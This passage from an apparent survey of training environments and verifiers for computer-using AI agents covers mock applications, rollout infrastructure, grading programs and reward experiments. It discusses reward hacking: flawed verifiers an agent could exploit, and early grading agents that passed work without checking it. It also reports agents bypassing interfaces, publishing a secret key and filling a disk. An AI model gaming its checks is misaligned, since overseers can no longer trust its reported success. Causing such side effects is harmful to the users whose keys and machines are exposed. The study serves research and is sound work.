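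A testing agent then opens the application in an automated browser and tries every control. It compares the behaviour with the plan and, where it can, the appearance with screenshots of the real product. It also looks for faults in the code, such as a button that does nothing or a change that the application fails to record. An unrecorded change would be especially harmful in training, because an agent could do the task correctly and receive no reward. The developer agent repairs the most serious faults first, and the two agents repeat the process until no fault in the top two severity levels remains. If the application reaches the limit on rounds before then, a person reviews it, and it stays out of the collection until someone fixes it.

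The resulting applications are working programs, and the median one has about 5,700 lines of code, 14 pages and five kinds of record. In the imitation of Jira, a project tracker, an issue can belong only to a sprint in its own project, and its status can change only along permitted paths. The imitation of the chat program Slack has channels, threads and reactions, but no notifications or administrator settings. None of the applications reproduces third-party integrations, slow networks, rate limits or rare server errors, so an agent trained only on them never has to log in again after a session expires. To avoid trademark problems, Wang and colleagues replace product names, logos and distinctive colours in the public release, which makes the imitations look less like the originals.

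### Echoverse: starting from the work to be done

Pandya and colleagues built fewer applications and put more into each. *Echoverse*, which includes the lodging site described earlier, consists of twelve *worlds*, their term for an environment together with its tasks and verifier. Ten each imitate one kind of application: email, calendar, team chat, a machine-learning platform, code hosting, banking, health records, forums, music streaming and lodging. The other two each give practice with a single awkward control. One has 100 small interfaces with different date pickers, and the other has 200 with nested search filters. For each of these two, the researchers also keep a separate set of unfamiliar designs for testing.

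Pandya and colleagues argue that the quality of each world matters more than the number of worlds, and that trainers should keep repairing the worlds while they train the model. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model by imitation on all twelve worlds, and its average success rate over their fourteen test sets rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. GPT-5.4, which supplied the demonstrations, scored 80.7%. Reinforcement learning on five of the worlds then raised the score on a separate set of held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%.

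Construction begins with *seeds*, short handwritten descriptions of scenarios, tasks and features. For the lodging site, a seed might describe a guest who books for three people and later changes the dates. Agents expand the seeds into a specification, and the specification into *claims* that a program can check. One claim might be that a booking for three guests creates a record with three guests. Agents generate the application only after these steps, with a database, a backend that applies the site's rules, and a browser interface.

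Verifier agents test each claim by operating the interface and reading the database behind it. Triager agents group the failures by probable cause, so that twenty failed bookings caused by one broken calendar become one repair job. Fixer agents change the database, backend or interface, check the repair, and undo it if it breaks something else. A world advances to the next stage when at least 95% of its claims hold and none of the remaining failures is serious enough to block its use. The agents then write tasks for it and keep repairing the faults those tasks expose, while people supervise the process.

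The planning agent for CUA-Gym-Hub works from a real product's list of features, whereas the Echoverse claims come from the workflows that the tasks will need. Pandya and colleagues therefore define *depth* relative to the tasks. A banking site can omit features that no task uses and still count as deep, but a lodging site whose booking form cannot set the number of guests is shallow, however many pages it has. This definition saves a lot of work and makes depth testable. However, an agent learning by trial and error will stray from the intended workflows into parts of the site that the claims do not cover.

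Some faults also remain after an environment meets the 95% threshold. In the code-hosting world, the backend supported an operation that the interface had no control for, so an agent using the browser could not perform it. Pandya and colleagues found faults like this by examining failed rollouts before treating the failures as evidence about the model.

An empty application is of little use for practice, so each world needs *seed data*, the records it contains before an agent starts. Some of these records, including the forum's 2.55 million comments, come from public collections. No comparable public data exists for email, banking or health records, so agents generate it under rules that keep the records consistent with one another. Realistic quantities matter because they make searching and filtering necessary, as when an agent has to find one message among 1,100 rather than among five.

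### Generating desktop programs

Both sets of imitations run in a browser. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses standalone desktop programs. Coding agents wrote all 182 programs, which fall into twelve categories, including picture editors, mail programs and spreadsheets.

For each category, one agent writes a list of functions, and others design several interfaces for it. Without a check on similarity, agents design nearly the same layout every time. Jin and colleagues therefore represent each design as a tree of windows, panels and buttons, count how many edits would turn one tree into another, and regenerate designs that are too similar. Their designs had a diversity score of 83.6, compared with 4.9 for a simpler design procedure.

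After coding agents write a program, another agent works through a fixed set of tests with mouse and keyboard and reports what failed. The coding agents then repair the program and the tests are run again, up to a limit of three versions. The average share of tests passed rose from 54.9% in the first version to 81.1% in the second and 91.5% in the third. In a separate comparison that started from 50.4%, repairs guided by these test reports raised the share to 83.1%, while repairs based only on reading the source code lowered it to 48.8%. Coding agents apparently cannot find most interface faults without seeing the program run. The 91.5% figure probably overstates the programs' quality, because the same tests guided the repairs.

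In a sample of 20 programs, each took about four hours and $71 of model use to produce. At that rate, all 182 would cost about $13,000.

Jin and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on recordings from these programs and tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three tries rose from 41.4% to 57.0%. Success rose from 28% to 59% on browser tasks, but only from 28% to 32% on spreadsheet tasks. The researchers call OSWorld strictly out of domain. Its products are not among the 182 programs, but 121 of the programs belong to categories that OSWorld also covers.

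### Predicting the next screen

A learned simulator takes the current screen and an action and predicts what will appear next. According to *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), its output can be a description in words, an image, or code that a browser can display. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) surveys systems including NeuralOS, which generates images of a desktop from a user's mouse and keyboard input, and GTM, which imitates software tools from a short configuration.

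*Computer-Using World Model* (2026) applies the idea to Microsoft Office. The model first describes in words what an action would change, such as a selected heading becoming bold, and then produces the resulting screenshot. It learned from recordings of agents using the real programs. An existing agent, not trained in the simulator, used it to preview several possible actions before picking one, which improved its decisions on Office tasks.

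They justify the simulator partly by saying that real software does not let an agent explore alternatives. That seems too strong, because Aggarwal and colleagues can restore a virtual machine to an earlier state in about three seconds. The case for simulation is stronger where licences or logins keep the real program out of a virtual machine. Even then, someone has to record enough of the real program to train the simulator.

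*AutoGUIWorld*, from October 2026, uses simulation for training. It plans a sequence of changes to an interface and has an image generator draw the screens. A further step marks where the agent should click, and automatic checks discard defective transitions. The researchers train an agent on the resulting synthetic demonstrations, then test it in real environments.

A simulator has to do more when it is used for reinforcement learning, because the agent can do things that nobody planned. If the agent leaves the guest counter at one in the booking example, the simulator has to keep that number consistent through the payment page, the confirmation and the list of trips, even when some screens don't show it. A running application stores the number in a database. A simulator that produces only screens has no such record, so the reward has to come from a judge, as on a live site. The simulator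 might also show a confirmation page whenever the agent presses "Confirm", because that page usually follows, and the agent would learn that careless bookings succeed.

### Starting every rollout from the same state

Each task needs its own starting state, but writing a new application for every task would be impractical. Wang and colleagues use *state injection*, in which a setup script sends the application a structured description of its data before a rollout, and the application displays whatever it receives. The same mail program can open with an empty inbox, an urgent project or a large backlog.

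The application keeps two copies of the state, an initial one and a current one. The setup script writes the initial copy, the agent's actions change the current copy, and the verifier retrieves the difference between the two. The application leaves out of this difference any fields that change just because someone looked at them, such as the time a message was last viewed. If a setup script writes only to the current copy, the difference includes the setup changes as if the agent had made them, which can corrupt the reward. Wang and colleagues list confusion between the two commands for writing state as a recurring mistake by the agents that write these scripts.

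Simultaneous rollouts also must not interfere with one another. CUA-Gym-Hub gives each rollout a random session number, and the application stores data separately for each number. One running copy of the mail program can therefore serve many agents, each with its own inbox. This *session isolation* takes few computing resources, but it depends on the application applying the session number correctly everywhere. The separate database copies in Echoverse avoid that risk. They are simple to make because Pandya and colleagues use SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file.

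Real desktop programs spread their state across files, settings and memory, so trainers save the whole virtual machine. Gym-Anything saves the disk after installation, after configuration and after task setup, so a new task on the same application can skip the earlier stages. Restoring a saved disk requires restarting the machine, which takes two to five minutes. A full *snapshot* also includes the machine's memory and running processes, so it restores the open windows in about three seconds. Pandya and colleagues' reinforcement learning run used 6,400 rollouts. For that many rollouts, three-minute resets would take 320 machine-hours, while three-second resets would take a little over five.

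Hundreds of complete copies of a disk would quickly fill a data centre's storage. Gym-Anything avoids this with *copy-on-write*, in which all machines read from one shared disk image and each stores only what it changes.

### Running thousands of rollouts at once

Wang and colleagues describe a training run with 2,000 virtual machines. Each update uses 16 rollouts for each of 128 tasks, or 2,048 in total. A router finds an idle machine, restores the snapshot for the task, and passes screenshots and actions between the machine and the agent. When the rollout ends, the router resets the machine and returns it to the pool. They start 20 rollouts per task and keep the first 16 valid ones, so a crashed machine does not hold up the update.

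Training the smaller model uses 192 GPUs, half to run the agent and half to update it. Both halves work at the same time, so a rollout may come from a version of the agent up to four updates old. A run of 1,000 updates takes about five days and 23,040 GPU-hours. These settings imply about two million rollouts, averaging seven minutes of machine time each. The paper contradicts itself on whether rollouts are the bottleneck. It rules this out in one passage, but in another it describes the training GPUs as comparatively idle while they wait for rollouts to finish. The paper's formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation, but the listed settings turn this off, so the actual runs probably skipped the division.

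The virtual machines themselves can be cheap. *OSGym* (2025) runs many copies of an operating system on servers with a lot of memory. Steps per second grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from tens to thousands, and the paper reports costs as low as $0.23 per copy per day. At that price, running 2,000 machines for five days would cost $2,300. The GPUs in Wang and colleagues' smaller run would cost ten times as much, even at one dollar per GPU-hour.

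Environments can still be made faster to prepare and smaller to store. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) keeps the software running between rollouts and shares its initial state among them. On VisualWebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, preparation fell from 10.4 seconds to 0.5, and a batch of eight environments finished about six times as fast, in 7.2 seconds instead of 44.8. The speedup for the whole batch was smaller on WebArena (2.2 times) and OSWorld (3.1 times). Extra storage per WebArena environment fell from about 6.6 gigabytes to 13 megabytes. All these measurements used eight environments at once, far fewer than a large training run needs.

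Builders can also make the application itself smaller. *ShopGym* (2026) generates imitation online shops of about 600 megabytes each, compared with about 60 gigabytes for WebArena. In a preliminary test, five virtual machines running 24 rollouts at a time completed 192 in about 25 minutes, or roughly three minutes per rollout. This shows that a small laboratory could train on such shops, although the test was not a full training run.

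At the other end of the scale, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors at Alibaba, enough to run tens of thousands of environments at once. Long tasks are also difficult to support because a machine has to keep working until the agent finishes. *RECREATIONWORLD* allows up to 20 hours for a rollout, so its machines preserve files, running programs and open windows throughout, and the system recovers from brief connection failures.

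### Which part of the system caused the gain

Working systems show that coding agents can build hundreds of usable applications, that resets can take seconds, and that thousands of rollouts can run at the same time. The training results are harder to interpret.

| System | Software | Claimed result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gym-Anything (Aggarwal and colleagues) | 200 real applications | 1.6% to 4.4% on its own test tasks, by imitation |
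| *CUA-Universe* | Real desktop software, with clicks and commands | Strong gains on its own benchmark and OSWorld |
| CUA-Gym (Wang and colleagues) | 94 mock web applications and 16 real desktop programs | 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified with the smaller model, by imitation and then reinforcement learning |
| Echoverse (Pandya and colleagues) | 12 mock worlds | 36.5% to 67.1% on its own test sets, by imitation |
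| SoftwareGym (Jin and colleagues) | 182 generated desktop programs | 41.4% to 57.0% on part of OSWorld with three tries, by imitation |

These gains are not a basis for ranking the systems, because the models, tests and numbers of attempts differ. They also don't show which feature of a system produced its gain, because each project chose its software, data, tasks, verifier, teacher and training method together, and then compared the trained model with an untrained one.

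The choice of teacher can make a large difference. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same small model separately on recordings from five teachers, using four of the Gym-Anything applications. Its score ranged from 15.8 to 25.3. The highest score came from Kimi K2.5's recordings, although Kimi K2.5 was itself one of the weaker performers on those applications.

Jin and colleagues did vary the software, training one copy of their model on recordings from generated programs and another on recordings from OSWorld's own applications. Scores on OSWorld rose from 41.4% to 57.0% with the generated programs and to 61.5% with the real applications. The second copy had the advantage of training on the applications used in the test, yet the difference between the copies is small compared with what both gained. Much of the improvement may therefore come from something the two sets of recordings share,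 such as examples of competent clicking in the right format. A copy trained on both sources scored 58.6%, so adding generated programs to the real applications did not help on OSWorld. On Jin and colleagues' own benchmark, however, that copy did best, scoring 47.5%, against 40.0% with generated programs alone and 33.3% with real applications alone.

The result for CUA-Gym is similarly ambiguous. Its 16 desktop programs include the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, which OSWorld also tests, and Calc was among the areas where the smaller model improved most. The gain on OSWorld-Verified is therefore little evidence that training on the 94 mock web applications helped. WebArena is a fairer test of those applications because its websites were not in the training set. The same model gained 3.7 points there, compared with 7.6 on OSWorld-Verified. Wang and colleagues ran each of their largest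 experiments only once because of the cost, so chance may account for part of either gain.

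## Construction reports: writing tasks and the programs that grade them

Besides software that resets quickly, training needs tasks. A task's instruction, starting state and verifier have to agree, and a small mistake in any of them can ruin the task. For example, an instruction might ask the agent to book Harbour Loft for three guests from 12 to 15 March. If the starting database already has another guest staying there on the 13th, no agent can succeed. If it already contains the requested booking, a verifier that checks only the final table will pass an agent that does nothing. If the verifier checks for two guests, training will discourage the correct booking.

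Experts can write tasks without these faults, but slowly. *We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents* (Wang, 2026) describes a trial in which PhD-level experts each produced three to five verified tasks a day. At four a day, one expert would have needed about 32 years to write the 32,112 tasks in CUA-Gym. Wang, the first author of the CUA-Gym paper, noticed that almost all the experts kept a coding agent open beside them. The agent drafted the grading script, and the experts ran it and had the agent fix what failed. Wang and colleagues automated this loop. Each accepted task cost about 43 cents, mostly for virtual machines.

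### Four ways to grade a booking

A *state check* is a program that inspects what exists at the end of a rollout, such as a file, a setting or a database row. A *before-and-after comparison* finds what changed between the initial and final databases. A *model judge* grades from screenshots, and often from the agent's closing report. Partial credit works with any of these because it only affects how the results of several checks add up.

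| Method | A false positive in the booking task | A false negative in the booking task |
|---|---|---|
| State check | Dana's booking existed before the agent started | The program looks for the booking number from its author's own test booking |
| Before-and-after comparison | The agent makes the right booking and also a second, unwanted one | The program allows no other changes, and the site has updated Dana's "last active" time |
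| Partial credit | An agent that books the wrong listing earns 0.75 | A checkpoint for opening the calendar gives nothing to an agent that typed the dates |
| Model judge | The confirmation page doesn't show the guest count, and the judge assumes it is right | The agent returns to the home page before stopping, so the last screenshot shows no booking |

A verifier that compares the state before and after a task will miss an unwanted booking if it allows extra changes, and will reject harmless side effects if it forbids them. A trainer can list the changes to ignore, as CUA-Gym-Hub does, but someone has to think of them in advance.

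With partial credit, the weights matter as much as the checks. If listing, arrival, departure and guest count are worth 0.25 each, booking the wrong listing scores as much as booking the right one for too few guests, though most travellers would mind the first mistake far more. The trainer could give no credit unless the listing is right.

State checks on desktop programs can also fail an agent that did the work but didn't save it. In a spreadsheet example from Wang and colleagues, the grading program prevents this false negative by pressing Ctrl+S before it opens the file, but an agent can then earn full marks without learning to save.

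Model judges are strongest when the result is visual. They can notice that a chart has no axis labels, for example, even if nobody wrote a check for that. They are weakest when the result is hidden. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared their own grading programs and a model judge with human graders. The programs agreed with the humans more closely than the model judge did, particularly when success depended on details that screenshots don't reliably show.

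### How CUA-Gym builds a task and its verifier together

Each CUA-Gym task begins as an instruction with a *context* of at least 300 characters, which describes what must exist at the start and what the correct result is. To cover an application's features, Wang and colleagues arrange them in a tree and draw tasks from all parts of it. The tree for the spreadsheet program Calc has 147 leaves. They reject instructions that closely resemble earlier ones. The tasks are still unevenly spread across applications, with 84% involving spreadsheets, documents, presentations, software engineering or system administration, although 94 of the 110 environments are mock web applications.

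The system then starts two virtual machines for the task. A building agent, which the paper calls the Generator, writes one script that creates the starting state on the first machine and another that creates a correctly solved state on the second. A grading agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward program. It can read the instruction and context and inspect both machines, but it cannot access the building agent's scripts.

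The system accepts the result if five conditions hold:

1. The script for the starting state runs without an error.
2. The script for the solved state runs without an error.
3. The reward program returns 1 on the solved state.
4. It returns 0 on the starting state.
5. An automatic scan finds none of a list of forbidden shortcuts in the reward program.

Otherwise, the grading agent writes a report and the building agent revises its scripts. The system discards the task if the two agents haven't agreed after five rounds. One task was to add an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario to a budget. The building agent gave both scenarios the pessimistic figures, so its "solved" state scored 0.65. The grading agent reported which figures were wrong, and the next version scored 1.

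Requiring a score of 0 at the start prevents an agent from earning credit for conditions that were already true. In the booking task, "Dana's card is still saved" is already true before the agent acts, so that condition can't earn points. The reward program can still use it as a gate, returning 0 if the card is gone. An instruction to leave everything else alone needs this kind of gate.

Keeping the scripts from the grading agent matters because an agent that knows how the solved state was built tends to check for details of the construction instead of the result. Suppose the building script inserts booking number 5401 with an empty message to the host. A grading agent that has read the script might look for exactly that row, and an agent that books the loft through the website would fail. Wang and colleagues also saw cruder problems in early prototypes, where the grading agent could read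 the scripts. It wrote programs that marked a chart as verified without examining it, or gave credit for a report just because the file existed.

The forbidden-shortcut scan now catches code of that kind, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from the separation. Reward and OSWorld scores rose together in training, which Wang takes as a good sign. But there was no comparable run without the separation, and other parts of the procedure could explain the result.

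The tasks then go through two filters. In the first, language models from different developers vote on whether the instruction is clear and the reward program sound. They can also suggest a better instruction, but the filter drops any task that would need a different setup or reward program. This step removed about 3,100 tasks. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each remaining task several times, and both the reward program and a model judge score the results. If the two scores differ too much, the task goes back to the grading agent. If every attempt fails by both measures, the system treats the task as probably impossible and drops it. This step removed another 1,278 tasks as either impossible or trivial. Together the filters rejected about 12% of the tasks on which the two agents had agreed.

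### What the agreement leaves unchecked

The agreement conditions test a reward program on only two states, but agents finish in many others. One task in the paper asks for formulas that pad employee IDs to five digits with the spreadsheet function TEXT. Its reward program, which the paper prints, checks for five zeros in a row anywhere in each formula. A formula with six zeros gets full marks, although it produces six-digit IDs. A correct formula that generates the five zeros with another function, REPT, would get only 0.3. The task still meets the conditions, because the solved state scores 1 and the starting state scores 0.

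A longer example asks the agent to highlight the rows of an expense sheet in which two amounts disagree. There are six such rows, and the program checks that exactly six rows are yellow, but not that they are the right ones. Trial rollouts can expose this kind of flaw if the teacher model highlights the wrong rows and the model judge detects the error. An agent in reinforcement learning makes many more attempts, so it has more chances to find the flaw.

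The two agents are also not fully independent, because both read the same context, including the expected result. If the context gives the wrong total for a column, the building agent may enter that total and the grading agent may require it. All five conditions would then hold, and only the filters could reveal the mistake.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their programs check only the final state. An agent that deletes a document and recreates it scores the same as one that edits it carefully.

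Filtering tasks by trial rollouts may also remove good ones. A task that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solves may be impossible, or it may just be too hard for that model. A stronger agent could learn most from the tasks that are possible but too hard for Sonnet.

### How Echoverse grades reading and writing

When Pandya and colleagues' agents write a task, they query the application's database and store the answer with the task as the expected result. A checking agent determines whether the task is possible by operating the interface, reading the source code and querying the database, rather than relying on a model's success rate. A task that GPT-5.4 fails can therefore stay in the collection, although it adds no demonstration for imitation. However, an error by the checking agent could leave an impossible task in the collection.

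In Echoverse tasks, the agent has to find something out, change something, or do both. "How much is Harbour Loft per night?" is a *read task*, and its stored answer is $140. Booking the loft is a *write task*, which the verifier grades by comparing the databases before and after. A task that combines the two receives the lower of its two scores, so a correct booking with a wrong answer scores zero.

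For a read task, the language model making the final comparison receives the question, the stored answer and the agent's answer. Its instructions allow for rounding and different units, so "150 MB" matches 157,286,400 bytes. Comparing these answers is much easier than judging from screenshots whether a 50-step rollout succeeded.

Even this narrow question can produce false positives. The instructions allow extra information as long as the correct answer is included, so an agent unsure which loft the user meant might pass by listing the prices of several. They also allow small differences in counts, although 41 unread messages and 42 may be different answers. The verifier for a pure read task doesn't check for database changes, so an agent that booked the loft while looking up its price would pass.

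The instructions for write tasks don't cover partly correct changes. They define a score of 1 as "all required changes are present" and 0 as no required changes or completely wrong ones. A booking with the right listing and dates, but with one guest instead of the number requested, fits neither definition. A good model would probably return 0 because a required detail is wrong, but the instructions should make this explicit.

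Pandya and colleagues treat the verifier as needing maintenance. In their chat application, the verifiers no longer matched the data, and only 34% of tasks could be graded. A repair raised that share to 99%. On the lodging site, the fault was in the application. Agents couldn't operate the guest counter reliably and left it at its default value, so bookings for several guests failed. Agents could complete 48% of the affected bookings before the counter was repaired and 78% afterward.

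### OpenComputer: correcting verifiers after real attempts

Wei and colleagues build tools for checking an application's state before they choose tasks for it. For each of 33 desktop applications, an agent lists the parts of the state that a program can reliably read. It then writes small commands, called *inspection endpoints*, that return this information in a fixed format. One endpoint might list a browser's bookmarks, and another might report the formatting of a spreadsheet cell. Depending on the application, the information comes from a debugging interface, a settings database or a saved file. Each application has about 18 endpoints on average, and the agent tests them on the running application, including with cases that should fail.

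Another stage proposes tasks without looking at the endpoints, because tasks designed around existing checks would favour whatever is easy to check. If a proposed task needs information that no endpoint provides, the agent adds an endpoint where it can. The finished collection has 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each, and the reward is the share of checks that pass.

Tests written in advance can't anticipate everything an agent might do, so Wei and colleagues also run a strong agent on about 15 easy or moderate tasks per application and save the final state of each rollout. A language model judges from the rollout whether the agent met each requirement, and the grading program checks the same requirements against the saved state. When the two disagree, the system works out which one is wrong. If the program is wrong, an agent repairs it and reruns it on the same saved state. This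 agent may change the checking code and its documentation, but not the task or the expected result, so it can't remove a disagreement by making the task easier. It also records each mistake for use in later grading programs.

This procedure uses a model judge to correct programs that are supposed to be better than model judges. This can work because a judge can point out a program's mistake without being more accurate overall. But if the judge and the program both accept a bad result, nothing triggers a repair. Choosing easy tasks adds to this problem because a strong agent will mostly succeed on them. Its successes help reveal correct work that the program rejects, but leave fewer chances to catch failures that the program accepts.

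### OSWorld 2.0: tasks written mostly by people

*OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark rather than a training set, shows what more human work per task can achieve. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of its 108 tasks. They learned each field by following tutorials and using the software, and looked for realistic workflows in online discussions and their own work. They prepared the files, set up the environment and wrote the grading code. A second annotator reviewed every proposal. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original OSWorld.

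XLANG Lab tried to get more tasks from other sources. Interviews with professionals produced good tasks but were expensive, and questionnaires produced few usable ones. Language models suggested tasks quickly, but with unrealistic input files and workflows that strung together unrelated operations. The models' task designs also overlooked alternative valid solutions, which left openings for reward hacking, so the annotators used the suggestions only as ideas. Wang, working on automated construction, similarly found that once agents could write reward programs, the hardest part was thinking of realistic and demanding tasks.

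One OSWorld 2.0 task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to follow a policy guide, match receipts in an email account with bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

The agent can put such questions to a *simulated user*, a language model that answers from a fixed set of facts about the task. An agent can get missing financial evidence by asking for it, but if it guesses, it submits an incomplete form. Six tasks test whether the agent asks when it should. Ten tasks change while the agent is working. In one, a chat message overrides a purchasing rule, and a later message changes the budget and the approved suppliers. The simulated user and the mid-task changes would both complicate reinforcement learning, because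 rollouts of the same task are comparable only if the messages and the user's answers are consistent.

Each task's verifier checks the final state against 27.25 checkpoints on average, which the agent can satisfy in any order. Programs decide about 88% of the total score, and language models decide the rest by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edited image meets the requirements. XLANG Lab tests each model judge on correct results and on wrong results that look similar, whereas CUA-Gym's agreement conditions include no such near misses.

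Quality assurance has three stages. A coding agent first writes tests for the grading rules. Two people then independently complete the whole task and check that it can be solved as written and that the checkpoints make sense. Finally, several leading agents attempt the task, which can reveal solutions that the annotators hadn't considered. At each stage, the annotators revise or remove faulty tasks. They look for undeserved credit, such as when a map task asks for a walking route but the grader would accept a driving route through the same points. They also look for correct work that loses credit over harmless differences in formatting.

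Even so, an agent can reach a good final state and still behave badly. XLANG Lab examined 216 rollouts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. In a separate check for side effects, one agent uploaded a software project as asked but published a secret key with it. Another filled the computer's disk to finish an audio task.

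### What partial credit rewards

The best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit, at a cost of about $72 per task. It therefore earned an average of 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. The later results for Claude Fable 5.1 are higher, with a similar gap between tasks completed and credit earned.

None of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length finished any task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes. An outcome reward would give these models nothing to learn from on such tasks, so partial credit may be the only usable signal for training on them.

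But agents can rank differently by partial credit than by tasks completed. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could both take several actions per step, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more credit (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). In Wei and colleagues' results, EvoCUA-8B likewise earned a higher average reward than Gemini 3 Flash (38.1% against 37.0%) but completed fewer tasks (10.9% against 16.4%). Training on partial credit could therefore raise an agent's average score without helping it complete many more tasks.

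This could happen through the group-relative advantage. Suppose a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and seven of eight rollouts pass 26 of them while the eighth passes all 27. With an outcome reward, the eighth rollout has an advantage of +0.875 and the others have −0.125. With partial credit, the advantages are +0.032 and −0.005, which are 27 times smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the two cases equal, though CUA-Gym's runs probably skipped that step. Division would also help less if the other rollouts' scores varied widely, because those differences would dominate the update.

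A trainer could reserve part of the reward for finishing. If half the reward depended on passing all 27 checkpoints, the last one would be worth about 0.52 instead of 0.04. However, this would make the reward more sensitive to errors in the verifier. Suppose each checkpoint wrongly rejects 1% of correct work, independently of the others. A perfect rollout would still earn 99% of the partial credit on average, but it would pass all 27 checkpoints only 76% of the time. On long tasks, checkpoints therefore need to be much more accurate to reward completion than to reward progress.

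## Training experiments that vary the reward

Partial credit and step rewards give an agent more to learn from on long tasks, but they can teach it the wrong behavior. Researchers test this by training copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards. The usual baseline is GRPO with only an outcome reward. The models in these experiments have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial agents.

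### Reusing rare successes

With an outcome reward, the agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. *ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) stores past successes for each task and, when all eight rollouts in a group fail, replaces one with a stored success on the same task. If the agent solves a task 2% of the time, 85% of groups contain no success, so after the first success, replay could make almost seven times as many groups useful. However, the stored rollout comes from an earlier version of the model and may contain actions that the current version would rarely take. To limit this problem, the store has a fixed size and drops its oldest entries.

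Lu and colleagues tested replay on UI-TARS-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already operate a computer. They trained it on 128 OSWorld tasks, with at most 15 steps per attempt. Its score on all of OSWorld rose from 23.5% to 26.0% with GRPO and to 29.9% with replay added. An older version of the model rose from 15.6% to 18.3% with GRPO and to 20.4% with replay added. In another comparison in the same paper, the newer model scored 27.3% with replay, so replay added between 1.3 and 3.9 points over plain GRPO, or about 5 to 14 tasks.

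The 128 training tasks were also part of the test. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues trained on 32 of them and tested on the other 96. The agent improved mostly on the tasks it practised. Success on those 32 rose from 43.8% to 68.8% with GRPO and to 81.3% with replay. On the other 96, success went from 55.2% to 52.1% with GRPO and to 56.3% with replay, one task more than before training.

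The trained agent did recover from a mistake, which an agent cannot learn to do from recordings of flawless work. When asked to make the 2 in "H2O" a subscript, it pressed the superscript button, noticed the result, and undid it with Ctrl+Z. Its success rate on that task rose from 25% to 62.5%.

### Choosing tasks the agent sometimes solves

Lu and colleagues ran the starting model 16 times on every OSWorld task and kept the 128 tasks it solved at least once. Pandya and colleagues used a stricter filter for their reinforcement learning run, giving the starting model four attempts at each task and keeping those it solved one, two or three times.

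A task's chance of passing this second filter is the chance that four rollouts include both successes and failures. The filter therefore removes most tasks that the agent has almost no chance of solving, but also two-thirds of those that it solves one time in ten, which might have become useful later in training. The selection also goes out of date as the agent improves. Pandya and colleagues note that a team at Amazon avoids this by tracking success rates during training.

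Lu and colleagues tested their filter by running GRPO on the selected tasks and on the full set. Training on the selected tasks produced higher average rewards and more variation in reward within groups. The higher rewards are to be expected, because the filter had removed the tasks on which the agent earned nothing. The greater variation is better evidence for the filter, but rewards on the training tasks can't show whether filtering produces an agent that does better on other tasks.

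### When a long run stops improving

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with outcome rewards on a larger scale in *ComputerRL*, using more than a thousand virtual desktops. A program grades each rollout, and if the rollout succeeds, every correctly formatted action in it receives a reward of 1. Their agents can call ready-made commands for each application as well as click, so their scores are not comparable with those of Lu and colleagues.

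After several hundred updates, the agents stopped improving and lost *entropy*, which measures how varied a model's choices are. When entropy is low, rollouts of the same task look alike, so they are more likely to all succeed or all fail. Lai and colleagues loosened the limit on how much a single update can change the model, which slowed the loss of entropy but also slowed learning.

Entropulse puts a round of imitation between two rounds of reinforcement learning. It saves the successful rollouts from the whole first round, picks some at random for each task, and trains the model to imitate them, so the imitation round needs no new rollouts. Because the saved rollouts come from many versions of the model, they contain different ways of doing the same task.

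Initial imitation raised Qwen2.5-14B's OSWorld score from 15.2% to 31.9%, and the first round of reinforcement learning raised it to 42.0%. Entropulse then increased entropy but left the score almost unchanged at 41.5%, and the second round raised it to 45.8%. A control run that continued without Entropulse had lower training rewards. The 3.8-point gain from the end of the first round to the end of the second overstates Entropulse's contribution because it includes the effect of the extra training. Reward curves from two other starting models had a similar shape, which suggests that the procedure does not depend on one model.

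Researchers disagree about another safeguard, a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Lu and colleagues removed it. Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn in *ZeroGUI* that removing it can let the model drift, and Pandya and colleagues kept a weak penalty. Lai and colleagues also kept the penalty, but replaced the earlier version of the model with a newer one before the second round.

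### Rewarding milestones

ADMIRE, a method from *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), adds rewards for progress, whereas replay and filtering leave the outcome reward unchanged. Once the agent completes a task, a language model reads the successful rollout and lists its key steps, such as "Search button clicked", as milestones for later attempts. If the agent then finds a shorter route, the model revises the list.

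A second, smaller model compares the description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if the two are similar enough. The agent has to reach the milestones in order. In a successful rollout, only the actions that reach a milestone receive the extra reward. In a failed one, every action receives a reward equal to the fraction of milestones reached, plus a bonus if it reached a milestone. The weight of these rewards shrinks during training, so the outcome matters more towards the end.

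Zheng and colleagues trained two models on AndroidWorld's simulated phone apps and also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, a phone version of the MiniWoB tasks. They compared ADMIRE with an outcome reward and with a *process reward*, which scores each step.

| Model and test | Before training | Outcome reward | Process reward | ADMIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, AndroidWorld | 18.1% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
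| 7 billion parameters, AndroidWorld | 32.8% | 39.7% | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, MobileMiniWob++ | 52.1% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, MobileMiniWob++ | 57.6% | 51.1% | 58.8% | 61.1% |

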